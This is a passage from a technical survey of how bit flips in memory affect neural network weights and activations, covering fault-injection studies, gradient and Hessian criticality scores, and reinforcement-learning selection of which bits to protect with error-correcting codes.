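Arithmetic on the number format can reduce the injections needed. Ruospo and colleagues estimate $p$ for each bit position from the average change that a flip makes to the weights. If the change is tiny, they set $p$ close to zero, and the formula assigns that position few injections. This cut the total for ResNet-20 to 207,837, with an average margin of 0.08% for the layers' failure rates. But in each of the largest layers, 13,577 of the 16,563 injections go to a single bit position, leaving about 3,000 for the other 31. If the estimate of $p$ is too low for a position, the experiment is unlikely to reveal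 the error.

*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the stored value, since flipping the same exponent bit can enlarge one number and shrink another. For each layer and bit position, it divides the values into ranges in which a flip has a similar numerical effect. It then injects more faults into ranges where values are common and the outcome of a flip is hard to predict. On average, it needed 11 times fewer injections into weights, and 45 times fewer into activations, than earlier sampling methods.

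### How many fraction bits can go unprotected

The broadest test of bit positions so far is by Mubarik and colleagues, who work at the chip maker AMD. They tested 16 models in FP16, BF16 and FP32, including image generators, language models, image classifiers and a speech recogniser. In the main experiment, they flipped one bit position in every number of the chosen tensor (an array of numbers) and measured the loss of quality. They then counted how many of the lowest bits could go unprotected without breaking a limit:

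- for image and text classifiers, accuracy could fall by at most one percentage point
- for speech recognition, the share of wrong words could rise by at most one percentage point
- for language models, perplexity could rise by at most 1%
- for image generators, the count stopped before the first bit position at which image similarity fell by more than 5 decibels in one step

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. A model that always split its probability equally among $k$ tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of $k$.

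| Models | FP16 | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generators (4) | 6–8 | 4–6 | 15–20 |
| Text-generating language models (5) | 9–10 | 6–7 | 22–24 |
| Speech recogniser (Whisper-small) | 9 | 6 | 24 |
| Text classifier (BERT-base) | 12 | 8 | 25 |
| Image classifiers, transformer (2) | 11–14 | 8 | 24–27 |
| Image classifiers, convolutional (3) | 10–11 | 7–8 | 23–24 |
| **Lowest of all 16** | **6** | **4** | **15** |

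Mubarik and colleagues recommend the lowest values, all three of which come from image generators, as safe limits for hardware that has to run any of these models. Most of the language models could lose any one of BF16's seven fraction bits and stay within the limit. Some counts extend into the exponent, such as the image classifier Swin-B's count of 14 low bits in FP16, which includes four of the five exponent bits.

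The image generators may look more fragile than they are. Their similarity score, PSNR, compares each picture pixel by pixel with the undamaged model's picture, so a different but equally good picture counts as damage. The limit allows a gradual decline, as long as no single step is too large. Mubarik and colleagues report that the FP16 and BF16 values stayed the same under some other limits but fell under stricter ones.

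Errors in the exponent are not all equally harmful either. In a milder FP16 test on Llama-3 8B, flipping the 1s bit of the exponent in 1% of the numbers raised perplexity from 6.64 to 6.81. Flipping the 2s bit instead raised it to 7.01, and flipping the 4s bit raised it to 98.6. This agrees with the arithmetic, since flipping the 4s bit changes a number by a factor of 16, compared with 4 for the 2s bit and 2 for the 1s bit.

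They also flipped random bits. All 16 models stayed within 1% of normal quality when up to one number in 10,000 had a flipped bit, and quality fell rapidly near one in 1,000. For a 16-bit format, one flip per 10,000 numbers is a BER of about $6 \times 10^{-6}$.

Nearly all of these results are for activations, not weights. In models with attention, the tests mainly targeted the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The tests also covered the outputs of feed-forward and convolutional layers, but they covered weights only in selected models. The hardware that Mubarik and colleagues propose keeps full error correction on weights because the network reuses each weight many times, so a lasting error affects every use.

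Softmax also converts attention scores into shares that add up to 1, so a finite wrong score, however large, can only misdirect attention, whereas a wrong weight can make a neuron's output enormous. The limits of 6, 4 and 15 bits therefore cannot be assumed to hold for stored parameters without supporting tests on weights. Mubarik and colleagues report that weights also tolerate errors in their low fraction bits, and suggest UEP for weights as future work, but they give no limits. The LSTM result suggests the same tolerance for FP32, though only for one small network.

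### Sign, exponent and fraction flips in language models

Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier*, flipped bits in each of the three BF16 fields separately in Llama-3.1-8B, Voxtral-Mini-3B and Qwen3-4B, at rates from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-3}$. They tested the models on PIQA, which has two-choice questions about everyday physical situations, and MMLU, which has four-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The table gives the worst results at a rate of $10^{-3}$, as a percentage of the accuracy without errors.

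| Field with errors | PIQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Sign (1 bit) | 97.3% | 84.2% |
| Exponent (8 bits) | 61.7% | 38.1% |
| Fraction (7 bits) | 96.8% | 94.0% |

The exponent results are about as low as guessing would produce. A model that normally scores 80% on PIQA would keep 62.5% of that score by guessing, and one that normally scores 66% on MMLU would keep 38%. But the errors include flips of the 128s bit, which alone could ruin the model, so the results are weak evidence for protecting the other seven exponent bits.

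Xie and colleagues conclude that the exponent always needs protection, while the sign and fraction can have less or none. The case for leaving the sign unprotected is weaker than the case for leaving the fraction unprotected. At a flip rate of $10^{-3}$ per bit, sign flips did more damage on MMLU than fraction flips, even though they affect only 0.1% of the numbers and fraction flips affect about 0.7%.

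Mubarik and colleagues seem to contradict the finding that flipping the sign bit has only a mild effect. They report that sign flips in BF16 weights raised the perplexity of Llama-3 8B to about $1.3 \times 10^5$. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so guessing every token with equal probability would give roughly the same perplexity.

The results probably differ because the experiments flipped different shares of the signs. Mubarik and colleagues do not give the share for this result, but their standard stress test flips the chosen bit in every number. Flipping a sign changes a weight by $2|w|$, so flipping a random share $f$ of the signs causes a total squared error of about $4f$ times the sum of the squared weights. At $f = 0.001$, the highest rate that Xie and colleagues tested, the error is 0.4% of that sum, compared with 400% if every sign flips. If so, the two results are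 compatible, but they do not show how much harm sign flips do between these extremes.

### Differences between layers

Peng and colleagues tested two text-processing networks in the same way and found layer differences like those Huang and colleagues found in ResNet-18. The first network, VDCNN, sorts news articles by topic and has 15 layers with weights. High error rates in any layer except 1, 14 and 15 seriously reduced its accuracy. Layer 14 alone holds 24% of the weights, so protecting it less would save a lot of redundancy.

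Their second network, CLIP, uses one encoder for images and another for text, and labels an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. Of its 125 layers with weights, the last layer of the text encoder was by far the most vulnerable. CLIP compares every image with the same encoded descriptions, so an error in that layer can affect the label of every image.

Mubarik and colleagues also found very large differences when they added small random noise to one layer at a time instead of flipping bits.

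| Model | Measure | Least sensitive layer | Most sensitive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Perplexity, compared with normal | 12.5 times | 174,520 times |
| Falcon-7B | Perplexity, compared with normal | 1.05 times | 189.9 times |
| BERT-base | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | −0.34 | −8.03 |
| Whisper-small | Change in word error rate (percentage points) | −0.64 | +86.90 |

Noise of this kind is not a reliable substitute for bit flips, because it changes many numbers slightly, whereas a flip can change one number enormously. In a separate test on an image generator, Mubarik and colleagues gave noise and bit flips the same variance, and the flips reduced image similarity by 28 to 40 decibels more. Layers could therefore rank differently under noise than under flips.

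Small experiments can also produce differences by chance. *GoldenTransformer* (2025) injected single flips into the fraction bits of GPT-2, one layer at a time, for ten layers with 30 random seeds each. Only one layer showed a statistically significant rise in perplexity. Ten independent comparisons at the 95% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. Mubarik and colleagues guard against this in their tests of bit positions with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of positions tested.

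### Rare collapses, easy tasks and combined errors

Average results can hide rare but severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 runs of random flips in the INT8 weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a BER of $3 \times 10^{-4}$. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most runs but rose above 100 in 26 of them (5.2%). The researchers then replayed faults from some of the failed runs one at a time and found that a single flip in certain places could cause a collapse, even though INT8 limits how much a flip can change a weight.

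If 5.2% of runs collapse, there is a 59% chance that ten repeats will include no collapse, but only a 0.5% chance that 100 repeats will include none. Even when a collapse occurs, the average may not show it clearly. A classifier with 70% accuracy that falls to zero in 5.2% of runs still averages 66%. Reporting the worst run and the share of runs that exceed the tolerated loss is more informative. When none of $n$ runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence.

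An easy benchmark can make dangerous bits look safe. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the same rate of sign flips lowered scores by at most 2.7% of their normal value on PIQA but by up to 15.8% on MMLU. Multiple-choice tests may also understate the damage, because the model only has to rank the right answer above a few others. When Mubarik and colleagues injected double errors into two language models, MMLU scores changed by only about 0.001 on average, but scores fell more on the programming test HumanEval, where one wrong token can make a program fail.

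Testing one position or one layer at a time can underestimate the damage, because the intact parts of the network may compensate for the error. In use, all the unprotected bits are exposed to errors at once. If corrupting any one of 30 layers lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, corrupting all 30 could lower it by 15 points if the losses add up, and possibly by more. The stress tests behind the limits of 6, 4 and 15 bits have the same weakness, since they flip one position at a time although several would be left unprotected.

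Mubarik and colleagues checked this for BF16 by exposing the five lowest bits of each number to a high BER and the other bits to a much lower one. At rates of $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-6}$, the perplexity of Llama-3 8B rose only from 5.3659 to 5.3682. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 did well only at lower rates, such as $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-7}$. For stored parameters, the equivalent check is to corrupt the unprotected bits of every layer together, at the BER expected from the memory, and to repeat the test often enough to catch rare collapses.

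## Estimate criticality without flipping every bit

Exhaustive injection soon becomes impractical as networks grow. A network with ten times as many weights has ten times as many bits to flip, and each test takes roughly ten times as long, so the total time grows about a hundredfold. Testing every bit of ResNet-20 took 37 days, so a network ten times its size would take about ten years. At one second per test, the 128 billion bits of an 8-billion-weight BF16 model would take about 4,000 years. To rank all the bits in a large model, an engineer therefore has to predict the effects of most flips rather than test them.

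### Gradient and curvature

Training minimises the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. If one weight changes by a small amount $\Delta w$, the loss changes by about

$$\Delta L \approx g\,\Delta w + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,\Delta w^2$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and $h$ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. To score a bit, the engineer works out $\Delta w$ from the number format and puts it into the formula. For bit $j$ of an INT8 weight with scale factor $s$, $\Delta w$ is $+2^j s$ if the bit was 0 and $-2^j s$ if it was 1, except that the signs are reversed for the top bit.

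Suppose weights A and B both hold the integer 19 (00010011 in binary), with a scale of 0.001. A has a steep slope and little curvature ($g = -0.5$, $h = 1$), while B has a gentle slope and strong curvature ($g = -0.1$, $h = 20$). Each cell below shows the gradient term plus the curvature term.

| Bit | $\Delta w$ | Loss change, weight A | Loss change, weight B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (top) | −0.128 | 0.064 + 0.008 = 0.072 | 0.013 + 0.164 = 0.177 |
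| 6 | +0.064 | −0.032 + 0.002 = −0.030 | −0.006 + 0.041 = 0.035 |
| 4 | −0.016 | 0.0080 + 0.0001 = 0.0081 | 0.0016 + 0.0026 = 0.0042 |

By the gradient alone, A's top bit is five times as critical as B's, but including curvature makes B's top bit more than twice as critical as A's. Flipping bit 4 changes the weight so little that the gradient term still determines the ranking, and A's bit is more critical. The gradient and curvature terms are equal when $|\Delta w| = 2|g|/h$, which is 0.01 for B and 1.0 for A.

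Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, computes the gradient $g$ for every weight at once, with about as much compute as a few ordinary runs. Curvature is harder to compute because the Hessian, the table of curvatures for every pair of weights, would have 72 billion entries even for ResNet-20. But backpropagating twice gives the product of the Hessian and any chosen vector without storing the table, and averaging over random vectors of +1s and −1s gives an estimate of each $h$.

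Many published scores use only the gradient term. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, model a flip as a sign change from $w$ to $-w$. The weight changes by $-2w$, so the squared gradient term is proportional to $(w\,g)^2$, which serves as the score. They averaged the five highest scores in each layer of an 8-bit ResNet-20. The two layers with the highest averages were also the two that a bit-flip attack hit most often in 50 runs, but that attack chooses its bits by gradient, so some agreement was likely. The score also fits two's complement badly, because a weight of zero scores zero even though flipping its top bit moves it by 128 steps.

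In *LEAN*, Rahaman and Bhunia (2026) avoid this problem by scoring each weight as the size of its gradient times the real 128-step change. They checked the score against real flips in an INT8 ResNet-18. Flipping the top bits of the 1,000 highest-scoring weights, one at a time, raised the loss by 0.0069 on average and by 0.031 for the worst 100. Flips in 1,000 random weights had no measurable effect. The score clearly finds dangerous weights, but 1,000 random weights out of 11 million are too few to show how many it misses.

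In the same experiments, Rahaman and Bhunia trained the network to lower its largest gradients. The share of weights above the original danger threshold fell from 1% to 0.35%, but corrupting the worst 100 weights still caused as much actual damage as before. The gradient is the slope at the weight's current value, and flipping the top bit moves the weight far from that value, so a small gradient does not guarantee that a flip will do little damage.

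### Where the expansion fails

Exponent flips are the extreme case. In *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025) give an example in which one flip changes an FP32 weight from 0.002 to $6.8 \times 10^{35}$. Even with a curvature of one millionth, the formula would predict a rise in loss of about $2 \times 10^{65}$. That prediction is meaningless, because the most damage a flip can do to a classifier is to make it misclassify every image.

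The formula can also miss damage completely. If a neuron's sum is negative for every test input, ReLU always outputs zero, so the gradient and curvature of its weights are zero. A flip that changes a weight enough can still push the sum above zero and send a very large value to the next layer.

Pranto and colleagues also tested whether training a network to withstand small changes protects it from bit flips. In a digit classifier with 21,840 parameters, 48.3% of the parameters had at least one bit whose flip reduced accuracy by more than a tenth. HERO, a training method designed for small, bounded changes, lowered this share only to 47.0%. Their own method, which penalises curvature during training, lowered it to 38.8%. Curvature is therefore somewhat related to sensitivity to large flips, but not enough to rank criticality reliably.

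For floating-point weights, the expansion is better suited to the fraction bits, where a flip changes a weight by at most half its size. For exponent bits, it is better to use fault injection or calculate the effect of a flip from the number format.

### The Hessian ranking in FKeras

Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024), in *FKeras*, rank bits in tiny networks that run entirely on one chip. Their main example compresses sensor data at the Large Hadron Collider, where radiation flips bits and the chip reloads its weights only every four hours. Their score for the weights is

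$$H' = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot \theta)\,v_i$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all the weights. Each $v_i$ is an eigenvector of the Hessian, a direction in which many weights change together, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in that direction. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with a random direction, multiply it by the Hessian, rescale it and repeat until it settles on the direction of strongest curvature. Find the next $k-1$ directions in a similar way.
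2. For each direction, compute $v_i \cdot \theta$, which measures how far the current weights extend along it.
3. Multiply that number by $\lambda_i$ and by each weight's entry in $v_i$, then add up the results for all $k$ directions.

Suppose two weights are 0.5 and 0.1, and there is a single direction, (0.8, 0.6), with curvature 4. The dot product of the weights and the direction is 0.46. The scores are 1.47 and 1.10, so the first weight ranks higher.

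The score approximates the Hessian multiplied by the weights themselves, which is not the curvature term of the expansion. It does not include the size of a bit flip, so it can rank weights but not the bits within them. To rank bits, Weng and colleagues list the top bits of all the weights in order of score, then all the second-highest bits, and so on down to the lowest.

They tested the ranking on three versions of the compressor and on an image classifier, all small enough that they could flip every bit once and record the true effect. In the classifier, a bit counted as sensitive if flipping it caused the network to misclassify even one of the 8,313 images it normally classified correctly. In the compressors, a bit counted as sensitive if flipping it raised the average error at all. The table shows how well each method ordered the top bits, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1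 for a perfect ordering and 0 for an unrelated one. "List order" ranks the weights in the order the software stores them, from the first layer to the last.

| Network | Weight bits | Sensitive bits | List order | Gradient | Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small compressor | 10,240 | 100% | −0.20 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Medium compressor | 12,720 | 63.5% | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Large compressor | 61,344 | 6.6% | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
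| Image classifier | 459,520 | 82.7% | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The Hessian gave the best ranking in every case, but it was only modestly better than the gradient, which takes much less computation. In the image classifier, the Hessian barely beat list order, presumably because the early layers were the most sensitive. When all bits were ranked together, the methods performed almost equally well. In the medium compressor, going from high bits to low in list order scored 0.57, the gradient 0.60 and the Hessian 0.61, so most of the benefit comes from putting high bits first.

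A ranking of bits is more useful the sooner it reaches all the sensitive ones. To find all of the most sensitive 1% of bits in the medium compressor, an engineer would have to go through the first 18% of the Hessian ranking, compared with nearly all of a random ranking. On this test, the gradient did slightly better than the Hessian in the medium compressor and worse in the other two.

Statistical sampling is not meant for this task, and it did badly. Even the version of Ruospo and colleagues' method that flips more bits missed 35% of the sensitive bits in the large compressor and 76% in the image classifier.

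### When a lower bit matters more

Weng and colleagues also compared their ranking with BinFI, an earlier method that assumes a higher bit is always at least as sensitive as a lower one. BinFI uses a binary search to find the lowest sensitive bit in each weight, then marks every bit above it as sensitive without testing them all. In the medium compressor, it missed 676 of the 8,080 sensitive bits, or 8.4%. The search fails when a bit that isn't sensitive sits above a sensitive one in the same weight.

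Weight A in the worked example shows how that can happen. Flipping bit 6 raises the weight and lowers the loss, while flipping bit 4 lowers the weight and raises the loss. Floating-point weights have other exceptions, such as the 64s and 32s bits, which Huang and colleagues found were nearly always 1.

The rule also fails when comparing bits from different weights. In the medium compressor, flipping some second-highest bits did more damage than flipping other weights' top bits, and flipping some third-highest bits did more than either. The FKeras ranking misses this because it puts every top bit first. Weng and colleagues say a better ranking would mix bits of different significance. The Taylor expansion does this automatically because it scores each bit separately.

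Weng and colleagues also tested whether results from single flips hold when many bits flip together. They flipped 960 random bits of the medium compressor at once, the number expected in four hours at the collider, and repeated this 14,000 times. Without protection, 13.4% of the runs had no errors. Protecting the 63.5% of bits that were sensitive in single flips prevented every error. This supports using single-flip tests to choose which bits to protect, although the protected bits were identified by flipping every bit individually, not by the Hessian ranking.

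### Train a classifier on a sample of faults

Another approach is to inject faults into a sample of bits and train a model to predict which of the remaining bits are critical. Traiola, Kritikakou and Sentieys (2023), in *A machine-learning-guided framework for fault-tolerant DNNs*, did this for two image classifiers, LeNet-5 and ResNet-18, each in four number formats. They injected an average of 292,000 single-bit flips per version of LeNet-5 and 2.1 million per version of ResNet-18. They labelled a flip critical if it reduced accuracy by more than a chosen limit, and acceptable otherwise.

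The model's inputs are the sign of the parameter, the position of the bit, the layer, the output feature map and the filter channel. They don't include the weight's size or gradient, so two weights with the same sign in the same channel of the same filter always get the same prediction for a given bit position.

The researchers first used a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their votes. Critical bits are so rare that an ordinary random forest can look accurate while missing most of them. The table shows the results, as counts per 10,000 bits, for LeNet-5 with 8-bit fixed-point numbers, a format close to INT8, and an accuracy loss limit of 0.5%.

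| True class and prediction | Random forest | Balanced random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, predicted critical | 9 | 30 |
| Critical, predicted acceptable | 20 | 0 |
| Acceptable, predicted critical | 7 | 610 |
| Acceptable, predicted acceptable | 9,962 | 9,359 |

The ordinary forest classifies about 99.7% of the bits correctly, but so does a rule that calls every bit acceptable, and the forest misses about two-thirds of the critical bits. A balanced random forest, which trains each tree on equal numbers of critical and acceptable examples, misses almost none of them but raises 610 false alarms for 30 critical bits.

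That is usually a good trade, because a false alarm adds some unnecessary check bits, whereas a missed critical bit stays unprotected and can push the accuracy loss past the limit. On these figures, the balanced forest is the better choice if missing a critical bit is more than about 30 times as bad as protecting a harmless one. Even with selection errors, protecting only the parameters marked critical saved up to 79% of the memory needed to code all of them.

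In the 8-bit ResNet-18, where critical bits were more common, the ordinary forest missed 11% of them and the balanced forest missed about 1%. The method is also more useful for a network that large. A standard LeNet-5 has about 62,000 parameters, so its 8-bit version has about half a million bits, few enough to test them all. ResNet-18 has about 90 million bits in the same format, so 2.1 million is just over 2% of them.

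### Scores from explanation methods

*Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (Soroush, Shirazi and Raji, 2025) uses layer-wise relevance propagation, an explanation method that tries to show which parts of a network produced a given output. The method starts from the output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 and two inputs added 3 and 1 to its sum, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. The researchers rank the weights by relevance, keep three copies of each weight in the top 1%, and take a majority vote among the copies.

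In AlexNet, trained on handwritten digits, protecting the weights chosen by relevance limited the accuracy loss to about 2%. When the 1% of weights with the largest magnitudes were stored in triplicate instead, accuracy fell below 30%. Choosing weights by relevance also preserved more accuracy than choosing them by magnitude in the image classifier VGG-16.

The published procedure weakens this evidence, however. It injects faults only into the top-ranked weights, the very ones that have three copies. It also flips only bit 29, the exponent's 64s bit, which in effect deletes a typical weight. Relevance should predict the effect of a deletion well, because it measures what the weight currently contributes. But a weight near zero has almost no relevance, and a flip of the 128s bit could still make it enormous. (The description of a separate memory comparison does mention random injection.)

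### Rankings tested on language models

Tests on language models so far mostly rank weights or layers, not individual bits. Rahaman and Bhunia scored each weight in three small models by multiplying its gradient by the size of the change a bit flip would cause. They treated the top 1% of weights as fully protected and attacked the top bits of the rest. Ten flips destroyed all three models when no weights were protected. With protection, the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B rose only from 12.2 to 12.5 after ten flips, but it reached 122 after 50. Qwen2-1.5B was almost unharmed after 20 flips and destroyed by 50, while the perplexity of Qwen2-0.5B had already doubled after ten. The score found the worst weights, but many dangerous ones ranked just below the 1% cutoff.

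*SANAI* compares two ways of choosing which layers to protect from such attacks. Ranking layers by weight magnitude never selected the small attention layers that the attacks target, and the models collapsed as if unprotected. A score that multiplies each weight by its gradient selected those layers even when the scheme covered only 10% of the weights. However, the main attack in these tests also selects its targets by gradient and magnitude, which favours the second score. For random errors, *SANAI* uses magnitude and reports good results, but those tests put errors only into the protected layers, so they cannot show whether magnitude selected the right layers.

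Gradients should predict the damage from a flip better than magnitudes, because the damage also depends on the weight's input. *Rotated Robustness* traced some of the catastrophic INT8 flips in OPT-125M to weights that share one input channel. Values in that channel reach about 6, while those in neighbouring channels mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same flip changes the neuron's sum at least thirty times as much as it would in most neighbouring channels. A weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so it reflects this difference, which the weight's own bits do not show, as long as the text used to compute the gradient activates the channel.

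Ranking whole components is cruder but easier to check. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports injecting 5,000 faults per model into GPU instructions. The output layer was especially vulnerable, and the normalisation layers were the least vulnerable. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost 30% of faults in the first layer caused errors, far more than in the middle and later layers. *Not All Errors Are Equal* reports that guarding only the vulnerable layers with checksums recovered most of the lost accuracy, with a fraction of the overhead of guarding every layer. Both studies concern faults in computation, so their rankings may not apply to faults in stored weights.

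### Choosing a method

For networks with up to about half a million bits, flipping every bit is simplest. For networks with millions of weights, the choice of method depends mainly on the number format. A gradient score suits integer weights and takes minutes to compute. A few thousand real flips, including some in low-scoring weights, will show whether the score is reliable. A classifier is safer for floating-point weights because it learns from real flips, including those in the exponent, but it needs far more of them.

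In a model with billions of weights, arithmetic on the number format and a gradient score are the only practical ways to rank every bit, but fault injection can still rank the layers. For its image classifiers, *SANAI* flips 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and sorts the layers by how much accuracy falls. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 large weight matrices in its 32 blocks, so testing each matrix this way would take 224 experiments, compared with 128 billion to test every bit.

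The single-flip scores all assume that flips act separately, which becomes less accurate as the error rate rises. At a BER of $10^{-10}$, an 8-billion-weight BF16 model has about 13 flipped bits, and the assumption is reasonable. At $10^{-6}$, it has about 128,000. Their gradient terms have mixed signs and largely cancel, while their curvature terms mostly add up, so ranking by gradient alone becomes less reliable. At such rates, it is better to rank the layers by injecting errors at the expected BER, and to use single-flip scores only to order the bits within each layer.

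## Choose which bits to protect within a redundancy budget

After ranking the bits by importance, the designer must still decide how many to protect. Each protected bit adds check bits, and the memory for them is limited. The designer sets a budget for check bits and looks for the selection of protected bits that keeps accuracy highest within it.

### The budget problem

Huang and colleagues express a selection as a set of bit masks, one for each layer. If every weight has $m$ bits, the mask for layer $i$ is a row of $m$ zeros and ones, $M_i = (\mu_{i,0}, \dots, \mu_{i,m-1})$. A 1 in position $j$ means the code covers bit $j$ of every weight in the layer. A separate mask for each weight would allow a finer selection, but those masks would take up as much memory as the weights. ResNet-18 has 21 layers with weights, so with FP32 weights its layer masks take only 672 bits in total.

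A code that turns $k$ data bits into a codeword of $n$ bits adds $(n-k)/k$ check bits for each protected bit. If layer $i$ has $|W_i|$ weights, the redundancy is

$$r = \frac{\text{protected bits}}{\text{all bits}} \times \frac{n-k}{k} = \frac{\sum_i |W_i| \sum_j \mu_{i,j}}{m \sum_i |W_i|} \times \frac{n-k}{k}$$

The problem is to choose the masks that maximize the accuracy $P(M_1, \dots, M_N)$ of an $N$-layer network while keeping $r$ equal to a target $\bar r$.

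The number of check bits needed per protected bit depends on the BER. Huang and colleagues work at a BER of 1%, at which a codeword of 8,191 bits contains 82 flips on average. For FP32 weights they use a BCH code that corrects up to 115 flips and has 1,469 check bits for 6,722 data bits, or 0.219 check bits per protected bit. They also consider an ideal code, the most efficient that information theory allows, which would need 0.088. Protecting one bit position in every FP32 weight therefore adds 0.0068 to the redundancy with the BCH code and 0.0027 with the ideal code. Dividing a published redundancy by the number for the corresponding code gives the average number of protected bits per weight.

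### If damages simply added up

Suppose that leaving a given bit position in a given layer unprotected lowers accuracy by a fixed number of percentage points, whatever else is unprotected. The designer can then rank the positions by accuracy loss avoided per check bit and protect them in that order until the budget runs out.

In this example, an INT8 network has three layers of 10,000, 20,000 and 70,000 weights, or 800,000 bits in total. The code adds one check bit for every eight protected bits. A target redundancy of 0.0125 allows 10,000 check bits. The damage values in this table are invented.

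| Layer and bit | Check bits | Damage avoided (points) | Damage avoided per 1,000 check bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, top | 1,250 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| A, second | 1,250 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| B, top | 2,500 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| B, second | 2,500 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| C, top | 8,750 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| C, second | 8,750 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

Ranking by the last column, the designer protects the top bits of A and B, then their second bits. These four positions need 7,500 check bits and avoid 22.5 points of damage. Sorting by damage alone would put C's top bit first. That bit needs 8,750 check bits, which leaves room only for A's top bit. Together, the two use the whole budget and avoid only 18 points of damage.

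Sorting by damage per check bit left a quarter of the budget unused because the next position on the list did not fit. Finding the exact optimum is the knapsack problem, the standard problem of fitting the most value into a limited space. Sorting usually comes close to the optimum when no single layer takes up much of the budget.

### Why damages do not add up

The assumption fails completely for the 128s bit of the FP32 exponent. The first layer of ResNet-18 has only about 9,400 weights, but at a BER of 1%, flips in this bit would hit about 94 of them. That is probably enough to reduce the network's accuracy to chance, however well the code protected the other layers. Protecting this bit therefore gains almost nothing until all 21 layers are covered. A designer who tested the layers one at a time, leaving the others exposed, would measure almost no benefit for any of them.

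Smaller errors can combine in the same way. Several unprotected positions can each seem harmless alone but together push the network past the error rate at which its accuracy collapses. Adding up the losses measured for each position separately can also overstate the damage, because a network already at chance accuracy has no more accuracy to lose.

Accuracy therefore depends on the whole set of masks, and there are too many possible sets to test them all. The three-layer INT8 example has $2^{24}$ (16.8 million), and an FP32 ResNet-18 has $2^{672}$.

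### Selective protection by reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues search this space with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its choices to increase a numerical reward. Their program goes through the layers in order and chooses a mask for each. It then flips unprotected bits at random, measures the accuracy, and starts again from the first layer. Huang and colleagues assume that the error-correcting code fixes every error in the protected bits.

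Before each choice, the program receives a description of the layer, called the state. The state lists the numbers of input and output channels, the filter's size and step, the size of the incoming feature map, the number of weights and the program's choice for the previous layer. It contains no measure of sensitivity. The program can learn that layers of a certain shape tend to be fragile, but once trained, it gives two layers of the same shape the same mask if its choices for the layers just before them were also the same.

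The method's two versions, TopBits and BitMask, differ in the actions they allow. TopBits sets only how many bits to protect, counting from the sign bit, so an FP32 layer has 33 options. BitMask can protect any combination of bit positions, which gives the same layer about 4.3 billion options.

They also keep to the budget differently. TopBits receives a reward of $P - P_0$, the accuracy with errors minus the accuracy without them. If its selection exceeds the budget, each layer in turn gives up one protected bit until the redundancy is low enough. BitMask instead pays a penalty for missing the target:

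$$R = P - P_0 - \begin{cases} \beta_+\,(r - \bar r) & \text{if } r \ge \bar r \\ \beta_-\,(\bar r - r) & \text{if } r < \bar r \end{cases}$$

Huang and colleagues suggest $\beta_+ = 1$ and $\beta_- = 0.05$. With a target of 0.04, a redundancy of 0.05 then adds a penalty of 0.01, the same as losing one percentage point of accuracy. A redundancy of 0.03 adds a penalty of only 0.0005. This small penalty keeps the search from getting stuck on selections with very little protection. Because the target is not a hard limit, the final redundancy is close to the target but rarely equals it.

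The method uses four small neural networks. The actor takes the state and outputs an action. The critic takes the state and the action and predicts the reward from that layer to the last. After each pass, the program draws examples from a store of recent results, adjusts the critic to fit the rewards, and then adjusts the actor to choose actions for which the critic predicts more reward. The other two networks are slowly updated copies of the actor and the critic, and each update moves their weights about 1% of the way towards the originals. The critic is trained partly on predictions of later rewards, which come from the slow copies to make training more stable.

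The baseline protects the same number of leading bits in every layer. When it was used with the BCH code on an FP32 ResNet-18 at a BER of 1%, accuracy fell sharply once the redundancy dropped below 0.04525. Learned selection lowered that threshold by 14.3%, to 0.03879. With the ideal code, it lowered the threshold by 25.7%.

The BCH thresholds correspond to about 6.6 and 5.7 protected bits per weight. Since the baseline can protect only a whole number of bits, it presumably works with seven and fails with six. The seventh bit, counting from the sign, is the exponent bit with place value 4, which is one of the dangerous bits according to the arithmetic on the number format.

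BitMask did better than TopBits overall in FP32, where it could skip the high exponent bits that almost always hold a 1. In the 8-bit format the two were closer, and TopBits sometimes did better. A higher magnitude bit always causes a larger error in that format, so BitMask's extra freedom mostly makes the search harder.

The gains were less reliable in two compact networks, LeNet-5 and ResNet-20, even though Huang and colleagues started those searches from the baseline's selections. In FP32, BitMask beat the baseline and TopBits roughly matched it, while the reverse was true in the 8-bit format. Both methods can make the same selections as the baseline, so a perfect search would never do worse. The weak results therefore suggest that the search was limited, and do not show that these networks need equal protection in every layer.

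### Larger networks and two storage devices

Peng and colleagues applied the method to VDCNN, the 15-layer news classifier, and to CLIP, the 125-layer image-labelling network. They kept the BER at 1% and extended the program to cover two more kinds of layer. The table gives the redundancy at which each method could protect the network.

| Network, format and code | Baseline | TopBits | BitMask |
|---|---|---|---|
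| VDCNN, FP32, ideal code | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| VDCNN, FP32, BCH code | 0.055 | 0.047 | 0.020 |
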